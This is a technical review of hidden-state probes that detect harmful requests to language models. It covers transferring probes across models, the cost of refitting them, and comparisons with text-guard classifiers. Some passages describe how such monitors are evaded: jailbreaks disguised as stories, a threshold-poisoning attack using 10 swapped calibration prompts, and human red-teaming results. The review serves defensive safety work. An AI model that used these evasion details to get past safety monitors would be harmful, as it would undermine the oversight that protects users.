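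Transfer between models of different sizes showed the same asymmetry. On a broad set of exam questions, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 0.948, almost matching the larger model's own probe at 0.960. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.505. If this held for safety, a developer could train a detector on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one, but the test covered only exam questions and one model family.

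### Fitting a bridge between models

A learned bridge can correct the stretching that changes angles. *PRISM* (2026) describes the procedure for a small source model S and a larger model R from the same family. Both process the same harmless prompts, and the bridge is a matrix W and an offset *b* such that

*h*_R(*x*) ≈ W*h*_S(*x*) + *b*

*PRISM* uses its map to transfer interventions, which are edits to hidden states that change a model's behaviour. A detector needs the map in the opposite direction, as in Duan's realignment. The two models can have different widths because the matrix W doesn't need to be square.

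A matrix W that maps between states of width 4,096 and 3,584 would have about 14.7 million entries, so overfitting is again a risk. *PRISM* first reduces each model's states to a limited number of principal components. With 100 components per model, the matrix to fit has only 10,000 entries. *PRISM* fits this matrix with ridge regression, then expands the result back to full width.

This reduction could discard the signal a safety detector needs, because the principal components of harmless prompts may leave out the direction that separates harmless prompts from harmful ones. Adding unlabeled harmful prompts to the fitting data should reduce this risk.

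According to Bakker and Louizos, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also transfer interventions between models, but fit a separate mapping for each pair. Ten models could require 90 mappings, one for each direction of each pair. Anchors require one stored set of hidden states per model.

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a detector, ACT-ViT, that is mostly shared between language models. It detects wrong answers, not harmful requests. ACT-ViT treats the hidden states from all layers and tokens as an image, with layers as the height and tokens as the width, and shrinks every image to the same size. A linear adapter for each language model converts that model's hidden states to a common width, and a shared network of a type designed for images makes the prediction. To add a language model, a developer freezes the shared network and trains only a new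 adapter.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the shared network on two of three models, then trained an adapter to add the third. They tested this on five datasets per model, and it beat ordinary linear probes in 13 of 15 cases. However, each adapter was trained on labelled answers from the new model, so the method still needs behaviour labels. Most of the gain seems to come from using all the layers and tokens, since training the whole system from scratch on one model and one dataset gave an AUROC only 0.003 lower on average than using the shared network.

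A reused network might still help when labels are scarce. In one test, it outperformed an ordinary probe trained on 10,000 labelled examples while using only 1,000. But the test used a new dataset on a model that the network had already been trained on, so it doesn't show that 1,000 labels would be enough for a new model.

The methods need different things from the new model:

| Method | What the developer fits | Labels from the new model |
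|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Nothing | None |
| Linear bridge | One map per pair of models | None |
| ACT-ViT | One adapter per model | Yes |
| New probe | One probe per model | Yes |

Bakker and Louizos compare anchors with raw swaps but not with a learned bridge, so their results don't show whether the probes that failed on Gemma and GPT-OSS would have worked with a bridge. A fair comparison would use the same 600 prompts both as anchors and to fit the bridge.

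### Alignment changes along with everything else

The successful transfers are evidence against a strict reading of the claim that a detector suits only models with similar alignment training. OLMo-3 comes from a different developer than any of the six source models and has its own alignment procedure, yet on Toxic-chat the transferred probe performed almost as well as a newly trained one.

The failures are much weaker evidence about alignment. Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B differ from the source models in pretraining data, size and design as well as in alignment training, and any of these differences could have made the probe fail. The small advantage of transfer within a family is also hard to attribute to alignment, because models in the same family tend to share their data and design as well as their alignment recipe.

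## What a new detector costs beside changing the model

If a detector doesn't carry over to a new model, the developer can usually fit another for a few cents of computing. Collecting new labels can raise the total to tens of dollars, and paying people to attack the new detector can raise it to tens of thousands.

### The computing for one refit

Suppose the new model has 7 billion parameters. The developer has 12,000 labelled prompts, the size of the main training set in *HSF*, and each prompt averages 60 tokens. For every token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use the same rule. It leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, which is small for short prompts.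 The total is

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 12,000 × 60 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁶ operations

Training the model takes about 6*N* operations per token, because it also requires computing how the loss depends on every hidden state and weight. The table compares the refit with one pass of safety fine-tuning over 12,000 examples of 300 tokens each, and with pretraining a redesigned network on 2 trillion tokens.

| Change | Operations | Time on one accelerator | Price |
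|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a new detector | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 100 seconds | $0.06 |
| Fine-tune the model for safety | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25 minutes | $0.84 |
| Pretrain a redesigned model | 8.4 × 10²² | 27 years | $470,000 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume an accelerator (a chip built for AI workloads) that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Real speeds and prices could be several times higher or lower, but that would affect all three rows alike.

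Safety fine-tuning is the realistic alternative to refitting a detector, and it takes only 15 times as much computing. Pretraining takes about eight million times as much as the refit. By that standard, *HSF* is correct that retraining takes relatively little computing, but hardly any developer would pretrain a model again just to block harmful requests.

That ratio depends on the fine-tuning method and the amount of data. LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the original weights, which lowers fine-tuning to about 4*N* operations per token and the whole run to about ten times the operations of the refit. A larger training set for the detector can close the remaining gap. WildGuardMix has 86,800 training prompts, and at an assumed 100 tokens each, running the model on all of them would take 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly more than the LoRA run.

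Almost all the computing goes into running the model on the prompts. Fitting a linear probe with 4,096 weights takes about four operations per weight for each prompt, so 1,000 passes over the data need 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or 1/50,000 of the total. A developer who tries eight penalty strengths at each of 17 layers with five random seeds fits 680 probes, which together add about 1%.

That holds if the developer stores the hidden states instead of rerunning the language model for every fit. One vector per prompt takes up 98 megabytes per layer at 16 bits per number. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recommends storing the hidden states on disk for probes that read a single layer. Anthropic's probes read every layer, which multiplies the storage, so its researchers generate the states during training instead.

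### Leaving the model's weights alone

A plug-in classifier like the Hidden State Filter doesn't change the language model. Every request it allows gets the same answer as before, so the developer only has to test the classifier.

A developer can also train the safety component together with the model, for example by adding a second output for harmfulness and updating the model's own weights along with it. Cunningham and colleagues mention two related methods, short-circuiting and latent adversarial training, which fine-tune a model using losses computed on its internal states. Training the model in these ways takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, but it may also change answers to harmless requests, so the developer has to retest the model's general abilities and any other detectors attached to it. Shire and Kim found that fine-tuning on safety data changed a frozen detector's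 false-positive rate more than general fine-tuning of the same length did.

Redesigning the network is a more drastic change. A developer may be able to copy the old weights into the parts that stay the same, but new parts start untrained, and a thorough redesign requires pretraining from scratch.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model costs less than a dollar by these estimates, so saving compute is a weak reason to prefer a plug-in. The better reason is that a plug-in doesn't change the model's behaviour, so all earlier tests of it remain valid.

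### From 288 parameters to 13.9 million

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes HERALD, a detector whose classifier has 288 parameters and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. At each layer, HERALD measures the cosine between the last token's hidden state and a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, this value tends to rise from layer to layer. HERALD summarizes the sequence of values in seven numbers, such as the final value and the share of layers at which the value rises, and passes them to the classifier.

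To build HERALD, a developer has to fit a direction for each layer of the language model as well as the 288 parameters. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, these directions contain 131,072 numbers. To find them, the developer has to run all the labelled prompts through the language model, which takes much longer than training the classifier.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses a much larger probe, a six-layer neural network, on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports 12.6 million parameters, but that counts only the first two layers, and the layer sizes it lists give a total of 13.9 million. Even this probe takes little computation to train. Fifty passes over 80,000 prompts, roughly the size of the paper's largest prompt set, take about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than 1% of what the language model needs to read that many 60-token prompts once.

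A bigger probe doesn't necessarily detect much more. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compares linear probes with polynomial ones, which also multiply together up to five numbers from the hidden state. By the paper's formula, the polynomial probe has about 257 times as many weights as the linear one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The validation prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the test prompts came from WildGuardMix's separate test set.

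| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The extra weights raised the test score by at most 1.35 points, while the linear probe scored about 10 to 12 points lower on the test prompts than on the validation prompts. For these prompts, better training data would probably help more than a larger probe.

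The design of the probe matters more when the prompts change in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts. Most versions of the probes that use the highest-scoring token or stretch of text missed 5% or less, though all of them had trained only on short prompts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes, because Google's training software was tuned for larger probes. On other datasets, linear probes trained with that software had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression.

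### Labels that carry over and labels that don't

If the labels describe the prompts, the developer can reuse them as they are. Assuming each prompt takes a minute to label, this saves 200 hours for a set of 12,000.

Behaviour labels require the new model to write responses. With 300 tokens per response, the model and an 8-billion-parameter guard that judges the responses would together need about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations for 12,000 prompts, 13 times as many as the basic refit. If only 1.5% of responses are unsafe, the developer needs 400,000 responses to collect 6,000 unsafe examples. That would take 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than the safety fine-tuning did, and cost about $24. The real cost would be higher, because accelerators write text less efficiently than they read it.

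However, a detector that reads responses doesn't always need new behaviour labels. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on complete exchanges between a user and an assistant, each labelled by whether it contains harmful content. The labels still apply when a new model reads the same exchanges. The risk is that the new model writes in a different style from the assistant in the training data. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges didn't improve their probe.

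The training set can also be small. Google trained its probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks, so these examples probably cost more than usual, but Google can reuse them for the next model.

### Searching for a design

Google's researchers trained each of their main probes with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and cut the starting design's test error by about half.

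A developer may not have to repeat the design search for every model. Designs from the Gemini work reached a median AUROC of about 0.975 on a varied set of classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. A new search might find a better design for the new model, but Google's results don't show how much better. The choice of random seed matters less than the design. Picking the best of 100 seeds lowered the test error by 0.008 on average, while the best design had an error 0.039 lower than the simple linear probe.

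Developers have to make other choices again, because the best layer and number of tokens may change between models. With the Hidden State Filter, the number of tokens chosen for one model failed badly on another. These searches need little computing, but someone has to run them and check that the best result isn't due to chance.

Setting the threshold requires running 1,000 benign prompts of 60 tokens through the new model, which takes 8.4 × 10¹⁴ operations and costs about half a cent. The operator also has to protect those prompts from tampering. Shire and Kim replaced 10 prompts in a stored set of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful ones, and the reset threshold then caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

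### Testing against attacks

Testing the Gemini probes required far more data than training them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists about 13,900 validation examples and about 54,400 test examples, 17 times as many as in the training set.

Some of these tests also take a lot of compute. One set has 812 benign prompts that average over 900,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model that accepted such prompts would need at least 10¹⁹ operations to read them all, a thousand times as many as the basic refit, and attention would multiply that again at such lengths. When Google trained probes on long prompts, training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts, and the weighted test error was 2.4%, compared with 2.5% to 2.6% for its best probes trained on short prompts.

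Automatic attacks avoid some of the labelling a new detector would otherwise need. Google applied a list of published jailbreaks to its harmful prompts, which gave 17,108 test examples without new labelling. It also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests as stories. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the detector and the language model then gave a harmful answer, so this test needs new responses whenever the model changes. Google's selected probe missed 42% of the disguised requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when asked directly to classify them.

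Human attackers cost far more. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, in about 198,000 attempts. That is 43 working weeks for one person and would cost about $87,000 at an assumed $50 an hour.

Whether a developer has to repeat this work for each model depends on the detector. Cunningham and colleagues compare text classifiers that protected different Claude models, arguing that the system's robustness depends more on the classifier than on the model behind it. By that reasoning, tests of a text classifier remain largely valid when the model changes. Tests of a probe are harder to carry over, because the refitted probe is a new classifier and may have new weaknesses. No published experiment has measured how much of the earlier testing still applies.

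### Access to the model and the number of refits

All of this assumes the developer can read the model's internal states. Shire and Kim assume the operator has the new weights. A company that rents a model through an online service usually gets only text back, so it can't fit a probe itself and has to rely on a text guard or the provider.

Besides access, live use requires the software that serves the model to pass hidden states to the probe. Google's paper thanks 15 people for their work on adding probes to Gemini. Developers can reuse much of that software for later models that run on the same system.

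An operator that updates five models four times a year, and refits six detectors per model after each update, would fit 120 detectors a year. The computing would cost about $7 at the estimate for 12,000 short prompts. Forty hours of human testing per detector would add 4,800 hours, or $240,000 at the same assumed wage. Many of those refits may be unnecessary, since a frozen probe often keeps its ranking through an ordinary update and needs only a new threshold.

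### When a text guard is cheaper

A text guard can protect a new model without retraining, but it has to process every request. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, monitoring with a language model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service. A smaller guard costs less. One with 8 billion parameters performs about 5.8 × 10¹² operations to read a 60-token prompt and a 300-token response, which costs about $32 per million exchanges under the same assumptions.

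A probe adds almost no computation to each request, because the language model already computes the hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma-3-27B, against 8 billion for a text classifier with 4 billion parameters. Their estimate assumes a hidden-state width of 4,096, which must be too low, because Oldfield and colleagues refer to coordinate 4,916 of the same model's hidden state. Even if the probe needs twice as many operations as estimated, the classifier still needs about 10,000 times as many as the probe.

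The break-even number of exchanges is the cost of a new detector divided by the guard's cost per exchange. If the operator expects more exchanges than that before the next refit, the probe is cheaper.

| Work repeated for the new model | Estimated cost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on existing labelled prompts | $0.06 | 1,750 exchanges |
| 12,000 new behaviour labels | $0.72 | 22,500 exchanges |
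| Behaviour labels with 1.5% unsafe | $24 | 750,000 exchanges |
| 40 hours of human attacks | $2,000 | 62 million exchanges |
| 1,736 hours of human attacks | $86,800 | 2.7 billion exchanges |

Each row includes only the cost of the work it names. The table also assumes that the text guard needs no new testing, which favours the guard. Still, it shows that whether a probe saves money depends strongly on testing. A service with a few million exchanges between updates would save money with a probe if it only refitted the probe and ran automatic tests, but not if it paid for a week of human attacks after each update.

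A small operator may pay more than $32 per million exchanges for the guard, because it has to stay loaded even when idle. Mohammad and Bayazıt estimate that a 7-billion-parameter guard needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, compared with 262 kilobytes for HERALD's directions. Reserving an accelerator for the guard at $2 an hour would cost about $17,500 a year, regardless of traffic.

The delay a detector adds can matter as much as the money spent on it. Khatri and colleagues report that their probe ran in under a millisecond, while the model took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate a response. They cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for text guards, so the delay may range from hardly noticeable with a small guard to a serious slowdown with a large one.

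A text guard's accuracy on a given text also doesn't depend on the model it protects, while a probe's accuracy does. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran HERALD on four models and compared its F1 scores on eight datasets with those of four unnamed text guards. The table shows the guard with the highest average F1.

| Detector | Average | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 98.4 |
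| HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 95.8 |
| HERALD on Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 94.3 |
| HERALD on Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 92.1 |
| Best text guard | 87.8 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 96.4 |

HERALD beat the guard's average on only one of the four models. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that, with all four models, HERALD beat every guard on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, but their figures support this only for OLMo2. An operator who moved from OLMo2 to Qwen3 and refitted HERALD correctly would still lose 4.6 points on average, while the guard's score would stay the same.

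Khatri and colleagues report an F1 of 83.5 for their probe on Aegis 2.0, against 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. But they trained a separate probe for each dataset, which gave each probe an advantage on data like its training data, and they took the guard models' scores from other papers.

### Probes in service at Google and Anthropic

Both companies combine probes with text classifiers. In Google's experiments, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a Gemini model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the combination had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe's own cost is negligible, this implies that it passed on about 2% of prompts. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8%, although the margins of error overlap. According to the paper, its findings informed the probes now running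 in public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's system uses a probe to monitor every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with three earlier ones. They count a vulnerability as high-risk if exploiting it produces detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

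| System | Computing, relative to the oldest system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.0187 |
| One text classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

The saving in the last row comes from replacing the small text classifier with the probe and from sending less traffic to the larger classifier. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the third system's cost, so removing it would lower the figure from 27.8% to about 6.4%. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, instead of about 10%, which brings the figure to 3.5%.

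An earlier version of Anthropic's text classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the oldest system in the table had the same overhead, the system with the probe would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because the protected models differ.

The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Because this is a single event, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is above even the oldest system's measured rate. The probe by itself also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

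When a probe decides which exchanges go to a text classifier, the probe still needs rechecking after a model update, because the update can shift its scores. If the scores rise, the text classifier receives more exchanges, so some of the damage appears as higher computing costs before it affects users. If the scores fall, harmful exchanges may never reach the text classifier.

In these papers, neither company gives the cost of refitting a detector to a new model release. Google's paper describes detector training for Gemini 2.5 Flash in detail but gives no procedure or cost for the next Gemini model. Anthropic's researchers fitted their experimental probe to Claude Sonnet 4 and the production version to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main text doesn't report how long the second fitting took, whether they tried the first probe on the new model, or how much of the testing they repeated. It does report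 a trial of the new system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, which measured how often it would refuse requests.
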